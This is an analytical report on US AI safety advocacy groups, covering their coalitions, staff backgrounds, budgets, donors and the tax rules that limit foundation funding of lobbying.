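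Politico described the group as promoting a "middle-ground approach to AI guardrails". Its methods have become more confrontational since then. In November 2026 it joined three other nonprofits in suing five AI developers. Lawsuits don't count toward a charity's lobbying limit, and neither do advertisements that avoid discussing particular bills.

### PauseAI US: local chapters and a treaty

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023. By 2025 PauseAI US had become "a different entity", according to Ben and Severin, who ran letter-writing sessions for PauseAI and wrote an overview of groups that volunteers could join. The US group has its own leaders and strategy.

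PauseAI US wants a global treaty that bans the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence until people know how to keep them safe and under control. In 2025 it had more than 15 local groups. The groups held public information sessions and ran workshops where people contacted their elected officials or prepared to lobby them in their home districts. Including its work in Washington, PauseAI US had held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers, according to Williams.

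CAIP had wanted a volunteer network too, because congressional staff ask lobbyists whom they represent. PauseAI US can answer that question better than most safety groups, at least in districts where it has a chapter. But its request for a treaty is much harder to grant than the request in the Senate letter. A supportive American legislator can speak in favor of a treaty or sponsor a resolution, but a treaty needs the agreement of other governments, above all China's.

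Neither Pause group is the most radical in the field. Ben and Severin also listed StopAI, which focuses on civil disobedience.

### The Future of Life Institute's advocacy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014 and best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause, now has its own 501(c)(4) for lobbying. In early March 2026 it also launched an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate elections that year. FLI said it wanted to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley.

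FLI supports both modest laws and drastic ones. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025), its head of US policy applauded Governor Newsom for signing SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. FLI has also gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, including those of the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. These positions are compatible if a disclosure law is a step toward stronger rules, but would conflict if legislators treated it as enough.

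The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also gave Encode what Williams called a fairly large grant, an exception to its usual practice of not funding 501(c)(4) organizations. Both groups signed the Senate letter, so its 20 endorsements did not all come from unconnected organizations.

### How groups begin and end

Groups in this field often multiply but seldom combine.

| Change | What happens | Example |
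|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | An organization sets up a legally separate one and keeps working with it | Center for AI Safety and the CAIS Action Fund |
| Spin-off | Part of an organization becomes independent | PauseAI US |
| Change of name | The same organization carries on under a new name | Encode Justice, now Encode |
| Closure | The organization stops work | Center for AI Policy, 2025 |
| Merger | Two organizations become one | No known example among the main groups |

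Affiliates are common mostly because the law limits how much charities can lobby. FLI has a lobbying affiliate, and the AI Policy Network has a similar relationship with the AI Policy Institute.

One of the field's funders, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, is also a spin-off. It came out of the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the donors that had turned CAIP down. ControlAI is harder to classify, because its founder left the AI company Conjecture but two of Conjecture's founders later joined him.

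Name changes can make the field look larger than it is. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still listed "Encode Justice" as a sponsor of SB 53, although the group was signing its own letters about the bill as Encode AI. A count of organizations based on such documents could easily include Encode twice.

Mergers in which two organizations combine their staff, money and legal identity seem rare. None of the main advocacy groups was formed by one, and no other group absorbed CAIP when it ran out of money.

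### Why they don't merge

The groups' descriptions of their own work suggest several reasons they remain separate, most obviously that they want different policies. ARI wants AI companies to continue under government standards, whereas PauseAI US wants a treaty to stop them, and a merged group would have to choose between these positions.

They also disagree about which subjects belong together. ControlAI works only on extinction risk, while Encode deliberately works on chatbots and children as well as bioweapons. Either would have to give up something it considers essential to its method.

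Funding probably also discourages these groups from merging. Williams reviewed publicly listed grants in 2025 and found that Open Philanthropy had supported ARI but no other 501(c)(4) advocacy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP, the CAIS Action Fund and Encode. Founders Pledge did not fund 501(c)(4) work. If two groups merged, a donor who liked only one of them might stop giving, and a charity that merged into a lobbying group could no longer receive tax-deductible gifts.

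Staying separate has a political advantage because two groups can give a bill two endorsements, while a merged group can give only one. Williams cites research finding that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more cosponsors, which improves their chances of passing.

The main argument against having many small groups is that they compete for policymakers' limited time. Some funders gave this as a reason for caution about advocacy. Williams thought the competition was mostly between AI safety and other causes. He gave the example of Representative Bill Foster, who toured CAIP's student demonstrations in 2025. Williams thought the visit had left Foster more interested, rather than less likely to accept another invitation, and Foster went on to attend other AI safety events. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one congressman who was already interested. Even if the groups do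 compete with each other, they could avoid most duplicate meetings by sharing their calendars, which is much easier than merging.

### The Pro-Human alliances

Safety groups form coalitions instead of merging. One coalition letter dealt only with SB 53, and most of its signers worked on children and media issues. In 2026 FLI helped organize much broader alliances under the name "pro-human".

FLI announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. Its supporters had written it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's article for FLI, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The Declaration has 33 principles, grouped under themes such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. Some are quite specific, such as no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for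 executives responsible for certain egregious harms.

The individual endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Unions also endorsed it, although none signed the Senate letter. The safety groups divided differently over the two documents, judging by the endorsers displayed on the declaration's website.

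| Group | Senate letter | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, The Alliance for Secure AI | Signed | Endorsed |
| ARI, CAIS Action Fund, Encode, Secure AI Project | Signed | Not displayed |
| ControlAI, PauseAI | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| AI Policy Network, The Midas Project | Did not sign | Not displayed |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | Did not sign | Endorsed |

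Only eight of the letter's 20 signers appear on the Declaration's website, counting one that appears through its affiliate. ARI, the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and Secure AI Project signed the letter but don't appear on the website. All four work on the text of particular bills, and they may not have wanted to defend a principle such as criminal liability while negotiating. ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign for a much larger change, had less to lose by endorsing a long list of principles.

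The Pro-Human AI Declaration is mainly a signature drive. The campaign group Ekō, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, is collecting more signatures from the public. It aims for one million (*Support Pro-Human AI*, 2026) and promises to deliver the statement to policymakers and company executives (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

On 15 September, the day before the Senate letter, FLI held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly for supporters in Washington. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke. The other participants included actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026).

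Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the speakers largely agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards but disagreed on which ones. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology before regulating AI at home. Doing both would be difficult because a government is unlikely to sign a treaty with a country trying to isolate it. The disagreement matters because fear of China was also the main argument against a pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said days earlier that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States.

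Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event, according to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*. Sanders was already working on his bill to ban superintelligence, so the Assembly mainly gave him publicity. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, found that four recent open letters on AI governance similarly shared worries but proposed different remedies.

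A third project, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is meant to coordinate actual work. It launched with more than 50 member organizations on the same day as the Assembly, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and executive director, Lara Galinsky, founded it with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact. Those three organizations sit on its steering committee with the Canadian AI research institute Mila and the philanthropic group Omidyar.

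The Pro-Human AI Coalition has five areas of work:

- aligning state, federal and international policy efforts
- designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- helping countries other than the United States and China to cooperate
- developing messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand for better AI products

ARI is a member of the coalition, although it isn't listed among the Declaration's endorsers. The Atlantic Council and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative are also members, but they do research and are unlikely to join a campaign for a particular bill, so the coalition is better suited to sharing research and messages than to lobbying for one law. In early December it was less than three months old, and its plans hadn't had time to have much effect.

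## Who works for these groups

A group that lobbies Congress about AI needs staff who understand the risks and staff who understand Congress, but few people understand both. Green-Lowe faced this problem whenever he hired for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). People with a record of caring about AI safety were mostly philosophers and computer scientists, who seldom knew how to operate on Capitol Hill. Lobbyists, lawyers and community organizers knew how, but few had thought much about AI risk.

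He hired both AI safety people and Washington people and had them train one another. The AI safety people learned to advocate, and the others learned why AI safety mattered and how to explain it. He thought this was working but said both kinds of knowledge took time to learn, and CAIP had its full team for only about five months. Most other groups rely more heavily on one kind of recruit.

### Former officials

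Doug Calidas, who runs government affairs at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. Someone with that background knows who makes the decisions in a congressional office, and former colleagues will usually return their calls. Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund, another former chief of staff, helped shape the CHIPS and Science Act and a federal framework for managing AI risks, according to the group.

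CAIP hired Brian Waldrip, who had helped regulate self-driving vehicles as a House committee aide, and Kate Forscey, a former adviser to a Silicon Valley congresswoman. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows that CAIP also used outside lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to two House members.

Policymakers who would dismiss an activist's warning about losing control of AI may listen to a defense official who has planned for wars. Brad Carson, ARI's president, was under secretary of the Army, and at least five others on ARI's team list served in the armed forces or worked for the Pentagon. Three of those five had ties to the Pentagon's National Security Innovation Network, which suggests that ARI recruits partly through personal connections.

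Mark Beall, who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, worked in government and consulting before he became an advocate. He was a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and later led strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*. He then co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that the State Department paid to report on the national security risks of advanced AI (VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*).

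### Researchers and campaigners

Peter Wildeford, the AI Policy Network's head of policy, spent five years as a data scientist and software engineer, then co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*. Andrea Miotti worked for a Brussels consultancy before he joined the AI company Conjecture and then founded ControlAI (The Org's *Andrea Miotti*).

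Nick Beckstead, who runs Secure AI Project, has the most extensive background in effective altruism (EA) of these leaders. He was an early employee of Open Philanthropy, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and chief executive of the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by FTX. He was later policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. He therefore knows the arguments and the donors well, but opponents can use his history to portray a state safety bill as an EA project.

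The Alliance for Secure AI has hired almost entirely from politics. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, organized the 2009 Taxpayer March on Washington, an early Tea Party protest, and ran Senator John Cornyn's 2014 reelection campaign, according to the group's *Staff* page. Its head of creative work previously ran digital media for the Speaker of the House and worked for Mitch McConnell. Other staff came from the Democratic National Committee, Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and the offices of Democratic lawmakers. This mix suits the group's advertising, which addresses conservatives and progressives in different terms.

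Humans in Control, a grassroots group started in January 2026, changed leaders in August to get more campaign experience. By then, its main work had become building and managing a large volunteer organization. Its founder, Vael Gates, handed over to Jon Warnow, who had co-founded the climate group 350.org and worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. Gates stayed on to help while looking for a better-suited role.

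Encode has followed a different path, promoting people from its own student movement and then hiring lawyers and legislative staff to work with them.

### A count of four teams

ARI, Encode and The Alliance for Secure AI publish short biographies of their staff, and Green-Lowe described CAIP's team in his 2025 appeal. The table sorts these people by earlier career, placing each person in the first row that fits any job in their biography. Internships and student jobs don't count, except work for Encode, which began as a student group.

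| Earlier career | ARI, November 2026 | Encode, July 2026 | The Alliance, March 2026 | CAIP, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress or a state legislature | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Federal agency or armed forces | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Campaigns, communications, organizing or lobbying | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| University or think tank | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Business, law, operations, other, or no earlier job given | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
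| Total | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

ARI's total includes a non-resident fellow. Green-Lowe described 12 people, but the table leaves out a communications director who had just resigned and a finance manager from an outside firm. Some classifications were debatable. Encode's Sunny Gandhi had done technical work at NASA but counts as an organizer because he was an Encode vice president while still an undergraduate. Carson goes in the first row because he had been a congressman, though his Army job may matter more to his work on AI.

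Of the 56 entries for the three surviving groups, 24 are for people who had worked in a legislature, a federal agency or the armed forces. None of the 56 is in the AI safety research row, compared with three of CAIP's ten. The order of the rows explains little of this difference. If earlier work for any AI safety organization came first, three entries would change rows: Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail at Encode, and Stephanie Justice at ARI. All three had worked for lobbying or public education groups, not as researchers.

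Joe Kwon, a CAIP researcher who had studied how AI models work internally, helped decide which systems the group's bill should cover. ARI gets some of its technical knowledge from outside advisers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Scott Aaronson, but notes they have no formal say in its decisions.

These teams don't represent the whole field. Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network are missing, and both would probably have more people in the research row. ControlAI is missing too, because it gives only the names and titles of nine staff. That list is probably out of date, since it omits Connor Leahy, who directs the group's American work.

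### What the biographies leave out

Someone's career is weak evidence of their beliefs. Green-Lowe had considered himself an effective altruist for 15 years, but he counts as a lawyer here. ARI co-founder Eric Gastfriend counts as a health entrepreneur, though Axios described him as an effective altruist when the group launched. Some people may therefore have joined these groups because of catastrophic risk, despite the zeros in the research row.

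Groups also choose which of their staff's past jobs to mention, and an organization that wants meetings with Republicans has little reason to advertise a link to EA. Some descriptions of staff experience are generous. Green-Lowe said each of his three government relations staff had at least ten years on Capitol Hill, but Mark Reddish's biography lists a trade association and no job in a congressional office. Reddish had probably spent those years lobbying Congress, which is useful experience but different from working for a member.

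The categories also don't show seniority. A former policy assistant on a House committee and a senator's former chief of staff each count once in the first row, though only the former chief of staff is likely to be able to reach a senator by phone.

### Turnover and moves between employers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) listed 36 people in May 2026. By late November, eight of them were no longer on the list and eight others had been added. Three of those who left had worked in AI safety or catastrophic risk research, and the table's rule would have included them in ARI's row, which is now empty. Three of the newcomers had military or Pentagon backgrounds. These changes made ARI's staff look more like those of other Washington organizations, but ARI doesn't explain the departures, and eight people are too few to establish a hiring policy.

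Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is also large enough to promote people, whereas a smaller group may have no better job to offer someone who does well. Between the previous version of ARI's staff list and the November one, its manager of government affairs became a director and a legislative analyst became a senior analyst.

When a group closes, the training it gave its staff can go to waste. Green-Lowe was already encouraging CAIP's staff to look for other work when he published his appeal, and he expected to have to replace some of them even if donors rescued the group. None of the ten people in CAIP's column of the table appears on the later lists from ARI, Encode or The Alliance, though they may have gone to other safety groups.

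Other staff have brought their knowledge from one safety group to another. Calvin worked on SB 1047 for the CAIS Action Fund, in partnership with Encode and state senator Scott Wiener, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. He then joined Encode and worked with Wiener on the successor bill. Justice was press secretary of The Alliance for Secure AI in March 2026 and had moved to ARI by autumn, so she appears twice in the table.

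The groups also hire from the agencies they want to influence. Rachel Hovde, a policy director at ARI, was a senior adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. She can judge which proposals the bureau could carry out.

Fewer people in these biographies came from technology companies, and those who did had mostly worked in public affairs. Riki Parikh, policy director of The Alliance for Secure AI, had worked for Meta and LinkedIn. Chris MacKenzie, ARI's head of communications, came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. People with this background know how companies argue against regulation, but none of the biographies in the count mentions building frontier AI models.

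The Center for AI Safety, the charity connected to the CAIS Action Fund, hired its president from xAI. Dan Hendrycks said national security officials needed "partners fluent in both worlds", according to BriefGlance's *AI Safety’s Power Play*. Green-Lowe's hiring problem was similar, but it involved Congress and philosophers rather than the Pentagon and AI developers.

It is hard to measure how many people move from safety groups to government offices or AI companies, because the groups' team pages drop people when they leave. Such moves could be common without appearing on the websites.

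### How people enter the field

The usual route into AI governance has been a research fellowship. At GovAI, a research organization, participants in the *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* spend three months on a research project of their choice with expert guidance. IAPS pays fellows for three months and pairs each with a mentor, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. These programs teach fellows the subject and give them a published piece of work and useful contacts, but a fellow can finish one without ever asking a congressional office to support a bill.

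In September 2025 the field had more than ten programs for training researchers but almost none for training lobbyists. An AI Safety Advocacy Fellowship ran for the first time that year, but it seems to have covered advocacy broadly, including journalism, and spent one week on policymakers. Most advocates already had at least ten years of professional experience, so promising graduates had few ways to start a career in advocacy.

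Several programs now offer part of what was missing:

- GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* accepts people from issue advocacy, communications and fundraising, and lets them do projects other than traditional research.
- Successif's free 17-week course, described in *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)*, teaches AI safety and policy professionals to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy.
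- FAI's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* takes policy professionals who may know nothing technical about AI. Each gets a mentor and completes a policy memo or project.
- FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* took 20 people for eight weeks in summer 2026. Staff of advocacy organizations had attended earlier rounds.

The two programs from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) teach AI to people who already know politics. They address the half of Green-Lowe's problem that the research fellowships neglected. Successif's course comes closest to addressing the other half, teaching politics to people who already know AI, but a course can explain how a committee works much more easily than it can help someone make friends on the committee's staff.

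Working in Congress is a better way to get those. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed AI fellows in congressional offices since before most of the lobbying groups existed, so some former fellows could now offer the combination Green-Lowe wanted. But no biography in the count mentions a Horizon fellowship. Former fellows may prefer to stay in government or join think tanks, or the groups may omit the fellowship because of its bad press in 2023.

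Some groups also train volunteers. Humans in Control uses what it calls a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who recruit and lead their own teams. It says it is too early to know whether these teams will last without close supervision. Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, has a program that teaches people ControlAI's method of approaching lawmakers.

Pay limits whom these groups can recruit at every level. CAIP paid below the market rate for experienced people in Washington, and many of ControlAI's staff could earn far more in the private sector. Miotti and colleagues expect it to get harder to find people willing to take such a pay cut as ControlAI grows. With a budget of $50 million a year, they would pay principal staff about $350,000. They think they couldn't match what AI companies pay lobbyists even with ten times that budget.

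### Do political professionals soften the message?

People who have worked in Congress know what congressional offices will refuse, and they may stop asking for it. Their access also depends on staying welcome, which gives them a reason to avoid alarming subjects. Someone who joined because of extinction risk is less likely to stop raising it.

The record since 2024 gives only limited support to the worry that these groups' staffing makes them too timid. The Alliance for Secure AI has no staff classed as researchers, but it sued five AI developers in November 2026. ARI asked for binding standards and court orders against dangerous systems while several of its former researchers were leaving. CAIP's experienced lobbyists worked for a group that spoke openly about extinction. Leaders seem to decide how bold a group's demands are, and they can hire political professionals to deliver a blunt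 message. But the AI incidents of summer 2026 made strong demands easier to make, so these groups might still have been too timid in a quieter year.

Advocates can also have good reasons to open with a softer message than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that many people find extinction hard to act on. The essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while advocates talked more about extinction. The survey doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall, and other polls found widespread fear in 2026. The essay also acknowledges that ControlAI persuaded many British politicians by warning of extinction.

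Committed amateurs may make serious mistakes. CAIP's founders were political novices, and people who knew its funders later criticized its hasty, mismatched hiring. But these critics also said it lacked technical expertise, which hiring more congressional veterans would not have fixed. Green-Lowe had never formally led an organization before he took over CAIP. He read management books and consulted an executive coach while building a team, raising money and rewriting a bill. CAIP may have suffered most from a lack of management experience, which people don't necessarily gain as researchers or policy aides.

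ControlAI says it does not need exceptional people. Miotti and colleagues credit its British results to "remarkably junior staff" following a fixed process. Its only employee in Canada, who was new to policy, met more members of Parliament in one month than any other lobbyist or advocate there. ControlAI told a reader that later hires should do at least as well, because they would inherit a tested script and a list of existing supporters.

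That is good evidence that beginners can get meetings, as Akash also found in Washington in 2023. It is weaker evidence that they can negotiate the text of a law. ControlAI needed a parliamentary lawyer's help to write its British bill. The group would recruit differently with $500 million a year. Miotti and colleagues would then hire American advocates "with very strong pre-existing networks", which suggests they think networks matter.

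ControlAI's first recruits may also have been unusually able, despite their short résumés. The British team was so small that a few talented people could account for much of the result. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza proposes testing this by studying how volunteers and other organizations do with the same method. If people trained by Torchbearer get similar results, groups could worry less about finding the rare person who knows both AI and politics.

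## Budgets, donors and headcounts compared

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the CAIS Action Fund together spent about $5 million in 2024, including salaries, lawyers and rent. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying alone in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Some safety groups spend far less than ARI, such as PauseAI US, which spent about $249,000 in 2024.

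### The main groups side by side

The budgets of ARI and the CAIS Action Fund come from their 2024 tax returns, which the nonprofit database Siviq reproduces. Longterm Wiki's *Pauseai Us* summarizes PauseAI US's return. Most of the other figures come from the groups' lobbying reports, staff lists and public statements. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | Founded | Legal form | Revenue / spending | Federal lobbying | Headcount | Known donors |
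|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | $5.2M / $2.6M (2024) | $230,000 (July–Sept. 2024) | 8 (2024), 36 (Nov. 2026) | Its founders, Open Philanthropy |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | $3.6M / $2.4M (2024) | $420,000 (2025) | 4 (2024), 1 listed (Nov. 2026) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Center for AI Policy (closed 2025) | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | – / $1.6M a year (2025) | – | 10 (May 2025) | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants, individuals |
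| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | 501(c)(3) | – | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Network | By 2024 | 501(c)(4) | – | – | – | – |
| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | – | $50,000 (April–June 2025) | 10 (mid-2026) | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| ControlAI | 2023 | British nonprofit company, US 501(c)(4) | – | – | Under 15 (2025) | Secure Future Research |
| Secure AI Project | By 2025 | 501(c)(4) | – | – | – | – |
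| The Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | 501(c)(3) | – | – | 10 (March 2026) | – |
| PauseAI US | By 2024 | 501(c)(3) | $288,000 / $249,000 (2024) | – | – | – |
| The Midas Project | 2024 | Nonprofit | Under $75,000 / – (2024) | – | 1 (2025) | – |

ARI reported $5.2 million in revenue for 2024, but $3.1 million of that was pledges donors had not yet paid. Under accounting rules, firm pledges generally count as revenue in the year donors make them. Without the pledges, ARI took in about $2.1 million, which was less than it spent. It ended the year with about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for roughly five weeks of spending.

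The CAIS Action Fund was in a safer position. Siviq shows that it had no unpaid pledges and held $1.9 million in cash at the end of 2024, enough for more than nine months of spending. Headcount is a poor guide to how much work a group pays for. The fund had only four employees, but nearly three quarters of its budget went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, compared with about 39% at ARI.

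ARI must cost much more to run now than in 2024. Its November 2026 staff list has 36 people. If each cost $150,000, about what the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) paid per person, the total would be $5.4 million a year, twice ARI's 2024 budget. The true figure could be lower if ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, employs some of them, or higher because experienced lobbyists are expensive. ARI paid Doug Calidas, who runs its government affairs, $463,054 in 2024. The CAIS Action Fund paid its executive director, Varun Krovi, $293,975.

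### Why these numbers can't be added together

A group's total annual spending includes its lobbying, and its revenue includes its grants, which are sometimes spread over several years. Adding lobbying to spending, or grants to revenue, counts the same dollars twice.

Open Philanthropy's support for ARI could easily be counted more than once. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, announced a two-year, $3 million grant to ARI. ARI's 2024 tax return lists $3.1 million in unpaid pledges. Kindora, another database of tax filings, lists a payment to ARI of $2,948,728 under 2025 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the funder's own 501(c)(4). These may be three records of one gift, in which case adding them would give about $9 million instead of $3 million.

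Lobbying reports can overlap too, because outside firms and their clients both file them. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026 that each showed the Open Philanthropy Action Fund spending $110,000 with the same firm. Both reports may describe the same payment.

The same problem may affect the largest available figure for ARI's lobbying. Legis1 puts it at $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026 but doesn't explain how it got the total. It also lists $980,000 in payments to three outside firms. If it added those payments to ARI's own reports, the true total would be closer to $1.8 million. The article also wrongly describes two of ARI's newly hired lobbyists as having no congressional experience; U.S. Congress' *Lobbying Registration* lists several Senate jobs for each. The table therefore uses a single quarterly report filed by ARI and published by the U.S. Senate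 (2024).

Federal lobbying reports also leave out state lobbying. The CAIS Action Fund's tax return shows $501,237 in lobbying fees for 2024, the year it sponsored California's SB 1047, so its federal reports probably omit some of that money.

ControlAI's finances are the hardest to determine because it works in several countries. The German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) lists €110,001–120,000 in donations for February to December 2025, all from Secure Future Research. The entry gives a Washington address, so it probably covers only ControlAI's American arm. The sum was too small to fund the whole group, which already had staff in several countries.

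### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest known supporter of ARI. Besides its grant to ARI, it gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does research and education. It declined to fund CAIP, but in 2025 former CAIP researcher Tristan Williams thought it was open to funding a new organization to train advocates.

Coefficient Giving could afford to fund much more of this work. Its Action Fund spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Most of the grants Kindora lists near ARI's went to other causes, including $2.5 million for work on plant-based foods.

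The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has spread its money more widely, as the table shows. Its grants have probably mattered most to groups that ask for more than Coefficient Giving's grantees do, though its grant to Encode was fairly small.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funded Encode, is also an advocacy group. It has done little fundraising since receiving a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

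Some other funders that care about AI safety, such as Founders Pledge, avoid lobbying groups altogether. Williams found no sign that the Long-Term Future Fund or the AI Risk Mitigation Fund had ever supported one. He found no public grants from Longview Philanthropy to such groups either, but Longview doesn't publish most of its grants.

Individual donors have more freedom. Secure AI Project told Williams that it especially wanted them, even small ones, to show that it had broad support. But lobbying groups now compete with election groups for these donors. After Williams published his essay, a donor adviser wrote that gifts to politicians and election funds seemed about five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s.

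Employees of AI companies became important donors in 2026, through groups such as Public First and Guardrails Alliance. International Business Times reported that by October, researchers and other technology workers were backing candidates in both parties who wanted stronger safeguards. Nearly all of these known donations went to elections, so they are weak evidence of whether the donors would pay for a lobbyist or a policy analyst in an ordinary year.

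### Why foundations seldom pay for lobbying

Tax law keeps much of American philanthropy's money from going to 501(c)(4)s. A private foundation pays a penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying. It may give to a 501(c)(4) for charitable work, but then it has to check how the group uses the money, which many foundations prefer not to do. Similar rules apply to the charities that run donor-advised funds.

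Gifts to lobbying groups also cost donors more because they aren't tax-deductible. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs the donor $65,000, while one to a lobbying group costs the full $100,000.

A rich funder can get around some of these limits by setting up its own 501(c)(4), as Open Philanthropy did. Advocacy groups can also operate as charities. PauseAI US does, although this leaves it little room to lobby. If it used the fixed formula for charities, its 2024 lobbying limit was about $50,000.

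### How much of AI safety money goes to advocacy?

In 2025, Williams tried to estimate spending on direct advocacy, meaning lobbying and similar work by 501(c)(4)s. He left out research and most public education. He began with the grants that funders publish and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy.

He thought the true share was higher, because published lists miss several kinds of giving:

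- Some funders don't publish all their grants, and some warn that political advocacy is one of the things they may leave out.
- Individual donors don't appear on the lists.
- A funder may pay through a separate organization, such as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose grants become public only when it files its tax return.

Williams gave the first two reasons, and the payment to ARI is an example of the third. Allowing for the missing money, he was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the funding world well suggested 1% to 10%, with 2.5% as the best guess. Williams then multiplied 2.5% by his estimate of all spending on AI safety.

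| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety spending per year | $400 million | $800 million | $2 billion |
| Share for direct advocacy | 1% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Direct advocacy per year | $4 million | $20 million | $300 million |

Williams gave only the middle figure in the last row. The low figure is the product of the inputs' lowest values, and the high figure is the product of their highest values. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

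The groups' budgets provide a rough check on these figures. ARI and the CAIS Action Fund in 2024 and CAIP in 2025 together spent about $6.6 million a year. For Williams's best guess to be right, the other lobbying groups and ARI's growth in 2025 would have to add about $13 million. That is plausible, but a figure of $300 million is implausible.

The estimate went out of date within about a year. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, had raised more than $100 million by the end of July 2026, five times Williams's figure for a year of direct advocacy. If everything else had stayed the same, adding $100 million would have raised the political share of AI safety money from 2.5% to about 13%.

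Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action can appear in one total as money for AI safety and in another as money from the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's gifts together with those of OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By that count, AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September.

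Election money also doesn't fix the problem Williams described, because it arrives in bursts before a vote and mostly buys advertising, while a lobbying group needs steady income to keep its staff for years. In 2026 PauseAI, the international group from which PauseAI US split, said it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last only until October. ControlAI was seeking $50 million a year in the same period. Donors had become much more willing to pay for politics, but only some groups were receiving the money.

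### Is research overfunded?

Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's former director, estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Williams thought the ratio was closer to five to one. He argued that Congress doesn't find good ideas by itself, and that most governance research is several steps away from anything a lawmaker could use. Someone has to turn a paper into a proposal, get a meeting with a busy staffer and answer the companies' objections. If AI could transform the world within five years, he thought, putting nearly all the money into more research made little sense.

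He also suspected that funders favored research out of habit. By his count, the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Funders preferred projects with quick, concrete results. A researcher can show them a finished paper, while a lobbyist may spend two years getting to know a committee's staff before a useful bill comes along.

Funders had serious reasons to be cautious, above all that advocacy could produce a bad law that lasts or turn one party against AI safety. Williams accepted that these risks justified higher standards for advocacy, but thought funders had set those standards too high.

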